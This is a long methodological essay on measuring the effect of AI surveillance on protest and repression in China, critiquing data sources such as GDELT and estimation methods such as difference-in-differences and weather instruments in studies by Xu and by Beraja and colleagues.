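An incomplete count of protests can still give the right percentage change if the share recorded stays the same. Suppose a database records half of all protests both before and after a city installs facial recognition. If protests fall from 100 to 80, the recorded number falls from 50 to 40, which is also a 20 percent drop.

Now suppose that 100 protests take place before the installation and 100 after it, but the share reported falls from 50 to 40 percent. The recorded number again falls from 50 to 40. A researcher would report that facial recognition had reduced protest by 20 percent, although it had prevented none. This is differential measurement error, meaning that the error in the outcome is related to the treatment.

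In general, if P is the true number of protests and s is the share reported, the recorded number is R = s × P. Comparing the period after the deployment (1) with the period before (0) gives

R₁/R₀ = (s₁/s₀) × (P₁/P₀)

This is 1 × 0.8 in the first example and 0.8 × 1 in the second, so researchers cannot tell the two apart from the recorded numbers alone. Comparing the city with others that have no facial recognition does not help either, because the share reported falls only where the police have the system.

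There are good reasons to expect such a fall. If police can identify a person in a crowd, they can also identify the person who filmed it, so witnesses may stop posting. Police who spot a gathering early may break it up before a reporter arrives. Officials who buy surveillance equipment may also put more pressure on local editors. The error could be in the opposite direction if footage from the cameras leaks, but this seems less likely where the police control the recordings.

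#### The defence of the Chinese data

Among their three reasons for trusting GDELT despite censorship, Beraja and colleagues cite research by Qin, Strömberg and Wu that found Chinese authorities have generally not targeted local unrest for censorship. *Media, Protest Diffusion, and Authoritarian Resilience* (2016) offers an explanation for why a government might allow reports of unrest, arguing that they need not threaten an authoritarian regime when the protesters' targets are local officials.

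This argument explains why Beijing might tolerate news of protests. Local officials have the opposite interest, since a report of unrest can damage their careers, and local governments buy the software in the main Chinese data. The estimate also depends on whether the database misses the same share of protests everywhere and always, not on how small that share is. A database that consistently misses 95 percent of protests can still give the right percentage change. But if it misses a larger share in places that have just bought AI, the estimate will be misleading, even if the database misses few protests overall.

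Beraja and colleagues also point out that GDELT's events differ in political sensitivity, which lets them test for selective censorship. If censors caused a fall in recorded unrest, the fall should be smaller for threats, which the researchers consider less sensitive than the other two categories. Similar results across the categories, discussed later with their weather estimate, therefore count against selective censorship. These results do not rule out a general reluctance to talk to reporters, which would reduce recorded events in every category.

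Their other check is against Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the United States government that covers protests in China. They report "very similar levels" in the two sources. This is the most useful of the three arguments, because Chinese censors cannot edit Radio Free Asia. But the two sources could report similar numbers of different protests, and similar overall levels do not show that their counts stayed similar in the places that bought the most AI. Radio Free Asia also depends on people inside China who are willing to speak to it and are subject to the same camera surveillance as everyone else.

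A stronger check would compare the two sources as each prefecture's stock of AI grows. If GDELT's count for the heavy buyers fell from 50 to 40 while Radio Free Asia's stayed at 50, the fall would almost certainly come from a change in reporting. If both fell to 40, either protest had declined or witnesses had become afraid to talk to anyone. Telling these explanations apart would require a record that does not depend on witnesses, such as satellite images of blocked roads, but few protests are large enough to appear in such a record.

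### Estimating what two lists both miss

Two incomplete lists can reveal roughly how many protests neither contains. Suppose that list A has 60 protests, list B has 50, and 30 appear on both. B contains 30 of the 60 protests on A, or half. If B also catches half of all the protests that took place, its 50 protests imply a total of 100:

N = (A × B) / both = (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

Together the lists contain 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different protests, so about 20 are on neither list. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked ones in a second catch.

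The calculation assumes the lists are independent, meaning a protest on list A is just as likely to be on list B as any other protest. It also assumes that every entry describes a real protest and that the researcher can tell when two entries describe the same one.

The comparison by Andirin and colleagues for Iran shows how much the estimate depends on the assumption that every entry is a real protest. For large cities outside the capital, the hand-made list has 66 protests and GDELT has 102, with about 50 in common. If all 52 of GDELT's unmatched entries are real, the formula gives (66 × 102) / 50, or about 135 protests. If half of them are false, GDELT's list shrinks to 76 and the estimate to about 100. If all are false, the estimate is 66, the number on the hand-made list.

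Censorship breaks the independence assumption, because a protest that officials try to hide is likely to be missing from both lists. Suppose that 100 protests take place and officials try to hide 50 of them. Each list includes 80 percent of the open protests and 20 percent of the hidden ones, so it has 40 + 10 = 50 entries. The lists share 32 open protests (80 percent of 80 percent of 50) and 2 hidden ones, or 34 in total. The estimate is (50 × 50) / 34, or about 74, although 100 protests took place.

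If officials hide more protests after buying AI, the method will even produce a false effect. Suppose they now try to hide 70 of the 100:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Protests that took place | 100 | 100 |
| Protests officials try to hide | 50 | 70 |
| Entries on each list | 50 | 38 |
| Entries on both lists | 34 | 22 |
| Two-list estimate | 74 | 66 |

Using one list would show a fall of 24 percent. The two-list estimate would show a fall of 11 percent, which is closer to the truth but still wrong, since protest did not change. The formula makes the opposite error when lists specialise in different kinds of protest. For example, a map of strikes and a collection of land disputes would share few entries, so the formula would greatly overestimate the number of missing protests. With a third list, researchers can test whether some pairs of lists overlap more than independent lists would,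 but no number of lists will reveal a protest that all of them are bound to miss.

### Arrests, prisoners, budgets and ratings

Measures of repression are usually by-products of something else, and each can move for reasons unrelated to how repressive a government is.

Arrests are the most direct measure of repression, but their number depends on how much protest there is. Suppose police make arrests at 20 of 100 protests in one year and at 15 of 50 the next. The number of protests with arrests falls, but their share of all protests rises from 20 to 30 percent. That share also depends on the kind of protest. Göbel found that small, peaceful labour protests in Chinese cities are very seldom repressed, whereas rural riots over land seizures, evictions or pollution almost always are. If the mix shifts towards rural riots, the share of protests with arrests will rise even if police behaviour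 does not change. Facial recognition further complicates comparisons because it may let police arrest people they previously could not have identified.

Lists of political prisoners avoid some of this because they leave out ordinary crime. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body, keeps a public database of them, and the study of China's Golden Shield programme discussed below uses political prisoners as its outcome. Such lists depend on court documents and on families, lawyers and activists willing to report a case, so they are open to the same differential error as protest counts. If surveillance frightens relatives into silence, the list will get shorter as repression gets worse.

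Police budgets are available for many places and years, but they measure spending, and most police work has nothing to do with politics. They are an especially bad measure of repression in studies of AI surveillance, because they include the purchase of the system being studied. If a city buys a recognition system for 50 million yuan, its measured repression rises before the system is in use. If the system then allows the police to employ fewer officers, measured repression falls, even if the city is no less repressive.

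Expert ratings are meant to measure repression as a whole. Freedom House rates freedom of assembly in its annual *Freedom in the World* report, and the Varieties of Democracy project has an index of freedom of peaceful assembly. As Andirin and colleagues note, such ratings typically appear no more than once a year and do not distinguish between preventing protests and breaking them up. They usually apply to whole countries, so they cannot show differences between Chinese prefectures. Some experts may also lower a country's score because it is known for surveillance. Because of that assumption, a study that used the scores as its outcome would then find that surveillance increases repression.

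### Measuring repression before protest appears

The measures above mostly capture what happens after people have protested. Andirin and colleagues call this suppression and set out to measure it separately from preventive repression (prevention). They began with a model of when a government would choose to prevent a protest.

In the model, people sometimes have a grievance. When they do, opposition leaders can announce a protest publicly, plan one secretly, or do nothing. Planning secretly is a burden on the leaders, but announcing publicly is not. The government looks for signs of a protest and decides whether to block it, for instance by closing a square or shutting down the internet. Blocking harms the government, and so does a protest that goes ahead. It therefore blocks when it thinks the probability of a protest exceeds the harm from blocking divided by the harm from a protest.

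Suppose the government loses 2 by blocking and 10 if a protest happens. It will block whenever it thinks the chance of a protest is above 2/10, or 20 percent. A public announcement makes a protest nearly certain, so the government would block it, and leaders stop making announcements. Protests still happen only when the government thought the chance was 20 percent or less. If the government instead lost 10 or more by blocking, it would never block, and leaders could announce every protest in advance.

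This is why prevention makes protest less predictable. The result comes from the researchers' model, not from direct observation. They use it to measure what they call preventiveness, which is 1 minus the cutoff. Preventiveness is 80 percent in the first case and zero in the second.

The number of protests alone would not be enough to measure repression. Andirin and colleagues imagine a country with a protest on half of all days. Its government may be strict, blocking whenever the chance of a protest is much above 50 percent, while opponents try to organise in secret on most days. The number of protests would be the same if the government were tolerant and opponents found it worthwhile to organise only half of the time.

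#### Security alerts

To find out which protests were predictable, Andirin and colleagues obtained security alerts for 2010 to 2019 from Crisis24, a company that warns business travellers about disruption. Unlike other protest databases, the alerts often mention protests before they happen, because clients want to know about trouble before they travel. The researchers checked the alerts against independent measurements of natural disasters. Crisis24 flagged a disaster in 89 percent of the country-months with a severe one, compared with 38 percent for a similar American government database.

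They built two monthly measures for each country. For suppression, they searched the alerts for signs of violence or arrests at protests. In the average country, 27 percent of protest days had such signs. For prevention, a country scores 0 in any month when a protest took place that the alerts had announced at least a day earlier, and 1 in every other month. In the average country, a little under half of protest days had an advance alert.

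In the model, a government that allows an announced protest is not preventing protests at all, so a score of 0 indicates no prevention. A score of 1 is harder to interpret, because a month without announced protests may reflect strict prevention or a lack of grievances. The researchers therefore treat the score as an upper limit on preventiveness. They tried to tighten this limit with data on internet searches, news and social media, but it changed little.

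The researchers tested the score on periods of martial law and states of emergency. In Bahrain in 2011, it rose during martial law even though protests continued, so it does not simply measure the absence of protest. Across all the episodes, the average score rose by 0.37 in the six months after real restrictions began, far more than in randomly chosen periods. It rose by only 0.15 after formal declarations, which was within the range expected by chance. The comparison covers only a handful of countries, and the researchers had to judge when the real restrictions started and stopped.

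The suppression measure, which covers the signs of repression that are easiest to count, arrests and beatings at protests, moved in the opposite direction. It fell by 0.19 on average in the periods of greater real restriction. The contrast between the two episodes in Zimbabwe also held more widely, with suppression predicting new international sanctions and prevention not predicting them.

Few studies of AI surveillance could use these measures unchanged. The scores apply to whole countries, and the alerts cover China poorly, matching only 1.9 percent of the 621 protests on the scholar's list. A researcher could build a local version by checking whether protests in each prefecture were announced on social media in advance, as long as censors had not deleted the announcements.

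The model is also limited because preventiveness, the quantity the score is meant to capture, depends only on what it costs the government to block a protest and what a protest would cost it. If facial recognition lowers the cost of blocking from 2 to 1, say because police can visit six organisers instead of closing a square, preventiveness would rise from 80 to 90 percent. But if the software only gives the police better information, preventiveness stays at 80 percent, even though the government would discover more secret plans and stop more protests.

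## Difference-in-differences and the Golden Shield study

Researchers who have records of deployment and of protest or repression still have to estimate what would have happened without the deployment. Many use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places that deployed with the change in places that did not. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) uses this design to study the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese programme of police databases, internet monitoring and street cameras.

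Suppose counties that adopt a surveillance system average 10 protests in the year before adoption and 9 in the year after. Over the same period, the average in other counties rises from 8 to 10.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting counties | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Other counties | 8 | 10 | +2 |
| Difference | 2 | −1 | −3 |

Comparing the two groups after adoption gives 9 − 10 = −1, and so does comparing adopters with their own past. Difference-in-differences corrects for both the adopters' higher starting level and the rise in protest elsewhere:

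(9 − 10) − (10 − 8) = −3

The calculation uses the other counties to estimate what would have happened without adoption. If protests in the adopting counties had also risen by 2, they would have reached 12. The actual number was 9, so the estimated effect is −3.

With many counties and years, researchers usually get the estimate from a regression with fixed effects:

Yᵢₜ = τDᵢₜ + αᵢ + ξₜ + εᵢₜ

Here Yᵢₜ is the outcome in county i in year t, Dᵢₜ is 1 if the county has the system that year and 0 if not, and τ is the effect of the system. αᵢ absorbs everything about the county that never changes, ξₜ absorbs whatever affects all counties equally in that year, and εᵢₜ is what remains. With two groups and two periods, the regression estimate of τ is exactly the −3 in the table.

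### Parallel trends

The estimate is right only if protests in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the system. This is the parallel trends assumption. If Y₀ is again the outcome without the deployment, it requires that

mean change in Y₀ among adopters = mean change in Y₀ among non-adopters

The groups may start at different levels, so one county can be poorer or more prone to unrest than another without biasing the estimate. But if its protests were already following a different trend, the estimate will include that difference.

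The assumption also depends on the unit of measurement. In the example, protests in the other counties rose by 2, or 25 percent. If protests in the adopting counties would also have risen by 25 percent, their counterfactual is 12.5 rather than 12, and the effect is −3.5. Because the groups started at different levels, their trends cannot be parallel in both numbers and percentages.

Researchers usually check the parallel trends assumption by looking at earlier years, when nobody had the system and any gap in trends must have another cause. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2021), in *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, describe the assumption as "partly testable" in this way. If protests in the two groups rose and fell together for ten years, it is more plausible that they would have continued to do so without the system.

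Passing this check does not prove the assumption, partly because protest counts are noisy and a small difference in trends is easy to miss. If protests in the adopting counties were already falling by one a year relative to the others, a researcher with four earlier years of data might not detect it. After three years the difference would be three protests, as large as the estimated effect in the example. *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends* (Chiu, Lan and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed 49 political science studies that used regressions of this kind. In at least six, the earlier trends made the assumption highly implausible. Most of the others showed no clear violation but had too little data to rule out one large enough to matter.

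The other reason is that something else may change when a county adopts the technology. A county might install cameras in the same year that it gets a harsher police chief, and earlier data could not reveal this. Adoption may also respond to the outcome itself, as when police buy equipment after a wave of protest. The next section covers that separate problem.

### When places adopt at different times

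Governments rarely install a system everywhere at once. Until recently, most researchers handled this staggered adoption by running a single regression on all the data. This is a problem because the regression uses places that already have the system as controls for places that get it later.

Suppose two counties would each have 10 protests in every period without surveillance. One adopts surveillance in period 2, and the effect grows from −1 to −3 protests as the police learn to use the system. The other adopts it in period 3, with a first effect of −1.

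| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Late adopter | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Between periods 2 and 3, protests fall by 1 in the late adopter and by 2 in the early adopter. Using the early adopter as the control gives

(9 − 10) − (7 − 9) = −1 + 2 = +1

The comparison makes the system appear to have caused a protest in the late adopter, although the system prevented one. This happens because the comparison treats the early adopter's extra fall in protests as the trend the late adopter would have followed without the system.

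The comparison between periods 1 and 2 is valid because the late adopter does not yet have the system, and it correctly gives −1. In this example the regression averages the two comparisons and gives an effect of 0, although the true effects are −1, −3 and −1. The problem would disappear if the effect were the same in every place and period, but de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille consider that unlikely in most applications.

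Statisticians have developed several estimators that avoid the faulty comparison. Callaway and Sant'Anna calculate a separate difference-in-differences for each group of adopters in each period, using only places that never adopt or have not yet adopted as controls, and then average the results. If a third county never adopted and stayed at 10 protests, their method would compare the late adopter with that county and give the correct −1. Sun and Abraham's method is similar, but its controls are only the places that never adopt or, if there are none, the last to adopt. In stacked difference-in-differences, researchers build a separate dataset for each wave of adopters and its controls, then analyse them together.

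The imputation method, proposed by Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess and by Liu, Wang and Xu, uses the regression above but estimates the county and year terms only from observations without the system. Researchers then use those terms to predict what each adopter's outcome would have been without the system, and subtract the prediction from the actual outcome. Other estimators match each place that adopts with places that have the same adoption history up to then, which also works when some places later abandon the system. All of these methods still require a form of parallel trends.

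Switching estimators seldom reverses a result. When Chiu and colleagues applied the imputation method to their 49 studies, every estimate kept its sign. But the estimates became less certain, and the number not statistically significant at the 5 percent level rose from one to twelve. They concluded that violations of parallel trends and a lack of data were bigger threats than staggered adoption.

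### Xu's theory of better information

Xu begins with the problem that dictators cannot easily tell radicals, who are likely to organise protests, from the much larger number of moderates, who might join one. People hide their opinions because they fear punishment. One solution, which Xu calls nonexclusive co-optation, is to spend money on benefits for everyone, such as welfare and public services, so that moderates stay at home and radicals have nobody to lead. The other is targeted repression, harassing or detaining the radicals, which requires knowing who they are.

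Suppose general benefits cost 100, a county has 10 radicals, and each detention costs 2. If only one suspect in a hundred is a radical, police have to detain 1,000 people to catch all 10, at a cost of 2,000. If surveillance raises the share to one in two, they need only 20 detentions, at a cost of 40, and repression becomes cheaper than general benefits. Xu therefore predicts that digital surveillance will increase targeted repression and reduce general benefits.

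The Golden Shield Project gave local police this kind of information. The Ministry of Public Security proposed it in 1998. The first phase linked local population databases, including a list of people the police wanted to watch closely, to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a petitioner on that list booked a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. Police could also search websites for signs of unrest and trace who had posted sensitive material. The second phase, known as the 3111 Initiative, added street cameras.

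The surveillance studied mostly predates facial recognition, which Xu describes as a recent addition. There were early exceptions. The New York Sun's *China Launches High-Tech Surveillance System* describes a company installing cameras with facial recognition software in Shenzhen, a testing ground for the project. The prisoner data also extend to 2017, by which time many Chinese police departments had bought facial recognition. The results are therefore evidence about databases, online monitoring and cameras, and possibly some facial recognition towards the end.

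### The first phase and police spending

The first analysis covers about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007. The outcome is each county's spending on its police, prosecutors and courts. In 2006 the ministry gave awards to about 40 prefectures for their work on the first phase. Xu infers that these prefectures had finished that phase by 2005 and that the other 280 or so finished later. The analysis treats counties in the award-winning prefectures as adopters and the years after 2005 as the period with the system.

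After 2005, security spending rose 11.6 percent more in the adopting counties than in the others. Xu then made the comparison in other ways, because county governments more inclined to repress might also have completed the system sooner.

An alternative, the lagged-outcome model, drops the county fixed effects and compares counties that spent similar amounts the year before. It gave an increase of 3.6 percent. Xu treats this as a lower bound and the difference-in-differences estimate as an upper bound, relying on a result in Angrist and Pischke's econometrics textbook. The lagged model's estimate is too small if parallel trends holds, and the difference-in-differences estimate is too large if the lagged model is correct. The bounds work only if one of the two models is correct, so the true effect could fall outside them if something else began to affect spending when the system arrived.

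The estimates are also closer than they look, because 3.6 percent is the effect in a single year and about three quarters of any increase carries over into the next. By the second year, the lagged model implies an increase of 3.6 + 0.75 × 3.6, or about 6.3 percent.

Xu also used trajectory balancing, a method from Hazlett and Yiqing Xu that gives more weight to comparison counties whose earlier spending followed a pattern similar to that of the adopting counties. The weighted group's spending follows almost the same path as the adopters' until 2005. The estimated increase with this method was 6.9 percent, and Xu reports that matching counties on their characteristics also supported the main finding. A follow-up test found no difference in earlier trends between the adopters and the weighted group, but this is weak evidence because the weights were chosen to make those trends agree.

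Police budgets are an imperfect measure of repression, for the reasons given earlier. Xu notes that the central government paid for most of the project, so its cost does not appear in the county budgets. But if counties had to hire operators or maintain equipment, their security spending could have risen without the police becoming more repressive.

### Street cameras and political prisoners

For the second phase, Xu turned to a more direct measure of repression, the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's database of political prisoners, and counted 4,531 detentions from 2006 to 2017 by county and year. The ministry and provincial governments introduced the cameras in three waves:

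| Cameras working from | Pilot places | Counties or city districts |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 4 cities | about 50 |
| 2010 | 22 cities | about 130 |
| 2012 | counties and districts chosen individually | about 470 |

Pilot counties detained 0.095 more political prisoners a year than they would have without the cameras, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.15. This is about one extra prisoner per county every ten years, or 60 a year across all the pilot counties. The increase is about three quarters of the average across all counties, which was 0.13 a year, though Xu describes it as almost a doubling. The percentage increase in the pilot counties depends on how many prisoners they would have detained without the cameras.

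The lagged-outcome model gave a similar estimate, 0.084. When Xu excluded Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest, the estimates were 0.109 with difference-in-differences and 0.042 with the lagged model. A few very repressive places therefore do not explain the result, though the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

### Welfare and other public goods

The evidence that surveillance reduced general benefits is weaker. Xu found that during the first phase, security spending in adopting counties rose by 28.8 million yuan relative to the others, while welfare spending fell by 30.7 million and agricultural spending by 9.9 million. Education spending also fell, but the drop could be due to chance. These are relative changes, so welfare spending may still have grown in the adopting counties, only more slowly.

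Some of this result is arithmetic, because the regression holds each county's total spending constant, so a rise in security spending must appear as a fall somewhere else. Xu argues that a simple budget squeeze is unlikely because the falls in the other three categories add up to about 60 percent more than the rise in security. But with total spending fixed, this only means that spending outside the four categories must have risen by about 16 million yuan. The pattern is consistent with the theory, but also with a local government that moved money from welfare into construction at the same time.

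Xu made this comparison in yuan and the earlier one in percentages. As the protest example showed, trends that are parallel in one are usually not parallel in the other. Xu's appendix repeats the analysis in percentage terms, so readers can at least compare the results.

For the second phase, Xu measured what counties provided rather than what they spent. Hospital beds fell by 2.4 percent relative to other counties, grain output by 4.7 percent and oil crops by 10.8 percent. Cotton fell by 12 percent, though with less statistical certainty. The numbers of welfare centres, welfare beds and pupils barely changed. Xu uses farm output as a proxy for government support to farmers and argues that city cameras are unlikely to have affected farming except through that support.

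The falls in farm output could equally be a sign of a problem with the design. If pilot counties were urbanising faster, they would have lost farmland to housing and factories whether or not they had cameras. Xu controls for population and industrial output, which should remove some, but perhaps not all, of this difference. A 10.8 percent fall in oil crops is a large effect to attribute to a county's decision to spend less on farmers after installing street cameras.

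### Were the counties chosen because they were restive?

Xu argues that local security concerns were not a major reason for choosing the camera pilots. The ministry wanted to demonstrate the technology to the rest of the country and spread the pilots fairly evenly across the 31 provinces. Xu also found that earlier political arrests did not predict which counties became pilots, and that prisoner numbers in the third-wave pilots and other counties followed almost identical trends before 2012.

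The evidence on earlier trends is the most persuasive of these points. An even spread across provinces does not show how officials chose counties within each province, and they may have picked the cities with the most protest. The test on past arrests is also limited, because most counties had no recorded political prisoners in most years, and a county can have unrest for a long time without appearing on the list.

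The first-phase adopters were prefectures that had won awards for building police databases. They probably had capable and ambitious police forces, which might have received larger budgets after 2005 even without the system. The project as a whole passed an official quality examination in November 2006, so the comparison prefectures may have finished their own systems soon after the adopters. If most of them had working systems by the time the spending data end in 2007, the estimate measures the effect of having the system a year or so earlier, which is probably smaller than the effect of having it at all.

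Timing is a problem for the second phase too. The largest wave of pilots, about 470 of roughly 650 counties, had working cameras from 2012, and Xi Jinping came to power late that year. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State* (Deng, Demes and Chen) describes increasing suppression of civil rights and intensifying mass surveillance from then until 2020. In 2013 the authorities arrested many prominent online critics.

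The year fixed effects remove the effect of a national crackdown only if it adds the same number of prisoners in every county. Suppose that pilot counties averaged 0.20 prisoners a year and others 0.10, and that a crackdown raised both by 70 percent, to 0.34 and 0.17. Difference-in-differences would give (0.34 − 0.20) − (0.17 − 0.10) = +0.07, most of the effect that Xu found, even though the cameras had no effect. Xu partly addresses this with models that compare percentage changes, and the result holds. Those models would still be misleading if the crackdown raised imprisonment by a larger percentage in cities, where lawyers, activists and camera pilots were concentrated.

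A researcher could check this by estimating the effect for the 2008 and 2010 waves alone, using only the years before 2012. Those waves include about 180 counties, so the estimate would be imprecise, but Xi's rise could not explain it.

### More arrests or better records?

The prisoner database depends on cases that reach human rights groups, so a longer list may mean only that more arrests became known. County fixed effects remove constant differences in how well these groups cover each county, but they do not help if coverage improved faster in the pilot counties, for instance because more lawyers there took political cases after 2012. Xu examines under-reporting in the appendix and also finds that the result holds after excluding internet-related arrests, about 10.6 percent of the total.

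Under-recording could also hide part of the effect. *Disguised Repression* (Pan, Xu and Xu, 2026) finds that the Chinese authorities are more likely to charge critics with offences such as tax evasion or soliciting prostitutes if those critics have larger online followings. Human rights groups may be slower to recognise these people as political prisoners, and databases that record hotel stays and journeys could give police more evidence for such charges. If so, the list would miss more political prisoners in the counties with the most surveillance.

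The kinds of cases added to the list would help separate these explanations. Human rights groups are likely to hear about a ten-year sentence for subversion almost anywhere, but may hear about a two-week detention only where they have good contacts. Better records would therefore be an unlikely explanation if the extra prisoners in pilot counties were mostly serving long sentences, but a serious one if most were detained only briefly.

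### Would a newer estimator change the result?

The three waves of cameras are a case of staggered adoption, and Xu's published estimates come from the standard regression. Xu's study is not among the 49 that Chiu and colleagues reanalysed, which are listed in their supplement. Nobody appears to have published a reanalysis with the newer estimators, although Xu's data and code are public.

The faulty comparisons probably matter little here. Goodman-Bacon showed that the standard regression estimate is a weighted average of all possible two-group comparisons. With the approximate wave sizes in the table above and about 2,200 counties that were never pilots, comparisons that use earlier pilots as controls receive only about 3 percent of the weight. If those comparisons were wrong by 0.2 prisoners, twice the estimated effect, the overall estimate would move by only 0.006. Newer estimators might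 still widen the uncertainty, as they did in many of the studies that Chiu and colleagues reanalysed.

The more serious problem is that the 2,200 comparison counties may also have had cameras. The pilots were meant to encourage others to follow, and *Integration edges China's safe cities into the future*, an article in the security trade press, reports that China's first-, second- and third-tier cities had all finished installing basic video surveillance. A county that installed cameras outside the pilot scheme still counts as a control in Xu's data. This is the same error as using the early adopter as a control in the example above, except that no estimator can correct it without data on when each county got its cameras.

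It may also explain an unexpected result, that the average numbers of prisoners in pilot and other counties had converged by 2017. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that citizens had learned to avoid surveillance. Similarly, Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, expect surveillance to strengthen everyday obedience in China at first, and less so as people get used to it. But the gap would also have closed if the other counties had caught up. Their numbers should then have risen towards those of the pilots, whereas if Xu is right, the pilots' numbers should have fallen.

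Procurement records would allow a more direct test. The camera contracts that Beraja and colleagues collected start in 2013 and identify the prefecture that bought the cameras. Researchers could use them to drop each of Xu's comparison counties from the control group once its prefecture started buying cameras. If catching up explains the convergence, the gap in 2017 should reappear.

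## Reverse causation and other confounders

Xu found little sign that the Chinese government chose its camera pilots because of local unrest. But Beraja and colleagues found that local police buy more facial recognition technology just after unrest. This is reverse causation, because the outcome influences the treatment. A researcher who ignores it may conclude that surveillance prevents protest when it has no effect, or that it causes protest when it prevents some.

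### Police purchases in the quarter after unrest

Beraja and colleagues estimated this regression:

AIᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = βUnrestᵢₜ + αᵢ + ξₜ + δₜXᵢ + εᵢₜ

Unrestᵢₜ is the amount of unrest in prefecture i in quarter t, and AIᵢ,ₜ₊₁ is what its public security agencies buy from facial recognition firms in the next quarter. The lag gives an agency time to arrange a contract. As in Xu's regression, αᵢ and ξₜ are fixed effects, here for prefectures and quarters. Xᵢ is a set of prefecture characteristics such as GDP, population and government revenue. Their coefficient δₜ can change every quarter, so purchases in richer prefectures can follow a different path from those in poorer ones.

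One standard deviation more unrest is associated with about 0.20 standard deviations more AI contracts (the estimate of β, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.28). The estimate barely changes with different control variables or when the prefecture's existing stock of AI is added as a control.

The standard deviation is 18.5 events for unrest and about 3.5 for police AI contracts. If the outcome is the number of contracts, as the notes to the results state, the estimate of 0.20 means about 0.7 of a contract per standard deviation of unrest, or one extra contract for every 27 events. Elsewhere the article describes the outcome as contracts per head, which would change this conversion. The average prefecture has 2.4 events a quarter, so doubling its unrest would add less than a tenth of a contract. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the few prefectures where unrest varies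 a lot, and it is a poor guide to what police do where there is little unrest.

The timing supports the idea that police were responding to unrest. Purchases were slightly higher than usual before unrest, much higher in the following quarter, and then fell back. The small early rise may mean that police anticipated some of the unrest, though an August 2021 draft by Beraja and colleagues reported no such rise.

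Camera purchases rose in the same quarter as AI purchases, and by more. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest was associated with a 0.44-standard-deviation increase in camera purchases, or about 5,500 cameras, compared with an average of 2,118 per prefecture per quarter. Recognition software needs clear pictures, so buying both suggests that police wanted a working system. But any later fall in protest could then be due to the cameras rather than the AI.

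In the August 2021 draft, unrest had no detectable effect on AI purchases by schools, hospitals and state banks, so police purchases did not rise merely because the whole local government was buying AI.

Something else could still increase both recorded unrest and police purchases of AI. If a city hosts an international summit, for example, foreign reporters might write about local disputes they would otherwise have ignored, and the police might buy AI equipment to protect the delegates. Recorded unrest and AI contracts would both rise, although neither caused the other. Beraja and colleagues drop events at the national or international level, but a local protest reported because of the summit would remain in the data.

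### How an instrumental variable works

To deal with such confounders, Beraja and colleagues used the weather as an instrumental variable, a source of variation that changes the suspected cause (here, unrest) and affects the outcome (police purchases) only through that cause. Weather may determine whether a planned march takes place, and the police cannot influence the weather.

Suppose favourable weather adds 2 unrest events in a quarter and is followed by 0.2 extra AI contracts. If the weather affects purchases only through unrest, each event leads to 0.2 / 2 = 0.1 extra contracts. Summits don't distort this estimate as long as they are no more common in favourable weather.

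The assumption that weather has no other route to purchases is the exclusion restriction. Let π be the effect of the weather on unrest, β the effect of unrest on purchases, and d the effect of the weather on purchases by every other route. The method then gives

(πβ + d) / π = β + d/π

which equals β only if d is zero. Suppose that favourable weather also adds 0.1 contracts directly, because good harvests leave local governments with more to spend. The estimate becomes (0.2 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.15 instead of 0.1. Now suppose that the weather adds only 0.2 events rather than 2. The estimate is then (0.02 + 0.1) / 0.2 = 0.6, six times the true effect. The same small violation does far more damage when the instrument has little influence on the suspected cause.

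### Building the weather predictor

China is too large and varied for one measure of weather, such as rainfall, to predict unrest everywhere. Beraja and colleagues started with 18 daily variables from weather stations, including temperature, rain, thunder, fog, wind speed and visibility. They let these variables interact, so that thunder, for example, could matter more when visibility is low. They also let the effect of the weather depend on whether unrest occurred in at least one other prefecture in China that day, because weather cannot stop a protest that nobody has planned. These combinations produce more than 300 possible predictors.

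An ordinary regression with so many predictors would mostly fit noise. The researchers used LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients. If U is unrest, Wⱼ is the j-th predictor and bⱼ is its coefficient, LASSO chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ(U − Σⱼ bⱼWⱼ)² + λΣⱼ|bⱼ|

The first part is the usual sum of squared errors, and the second is the penalty, whose size depends on λ. A predictor keeps a nonzero coefficient only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh its penalty, so most drop out. The procedure also leaves researchers less freedom to try different weather measures until one gives the result they hoped for.

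The researchers also used cross-fitting. They randomly divided the data into ten parts and predicted unrest in each part with coefficients estimated from the other nine, so no observation affected the coefficients used to predict it. They then added up the predictions by quarter.

The most important predictors were thunder on days with unrest elsewhere, thunder combined with visibility, and rain combined with air pressure on days with unrest elsewhere. Their coefficients are positive, so thunder counts as weather that favours unrest. This is odd if people march because the weather is pleasant, and the 2021 draft described the instrument as "fine weather". The published article suggests more broadly that extreme weather may cause hardship and anger at the government's response, and may make it harder to mobilise police.

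### How much the weather estimate adds

With this predictor, one standard deviation more unrest leads to about 0.38 standard deviations more AI contracts, almost twice the ordinary estimate of 0.20. But the result depends on the random seed that determines how the data are divided into ten parts. The researchers tried the first 100 seeds, and seed 1, which they used for the published estimate, gave a higher estimate than most. The median estimate across the 100 seeds was 0.241, which is a fairer summary and is close to the ordinary estimate.

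The estimated effect stayed positive across alternative specifications, but its size varied. Beraja and colleagues also tried a simpler predictor that used only rain, thunder and wind, a version that looked for unrest elsewhere within a week instead of a day, and two estimators that are less prone to bias when there are many instruments. Every estimate was between about 0.20 and 0.40 and statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

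They suggest that the weather estimate may be larger than the ordinary estimate because errors in the unrest data pull the ordinary one towards zero. That is plausible, given how many false events GDELT contains. But the weather estimate would also be too large if weather affected purchases directly, because that effect would be divided by weather's weak effect on unrest. With the median seed, the difference between the two estimates is small.

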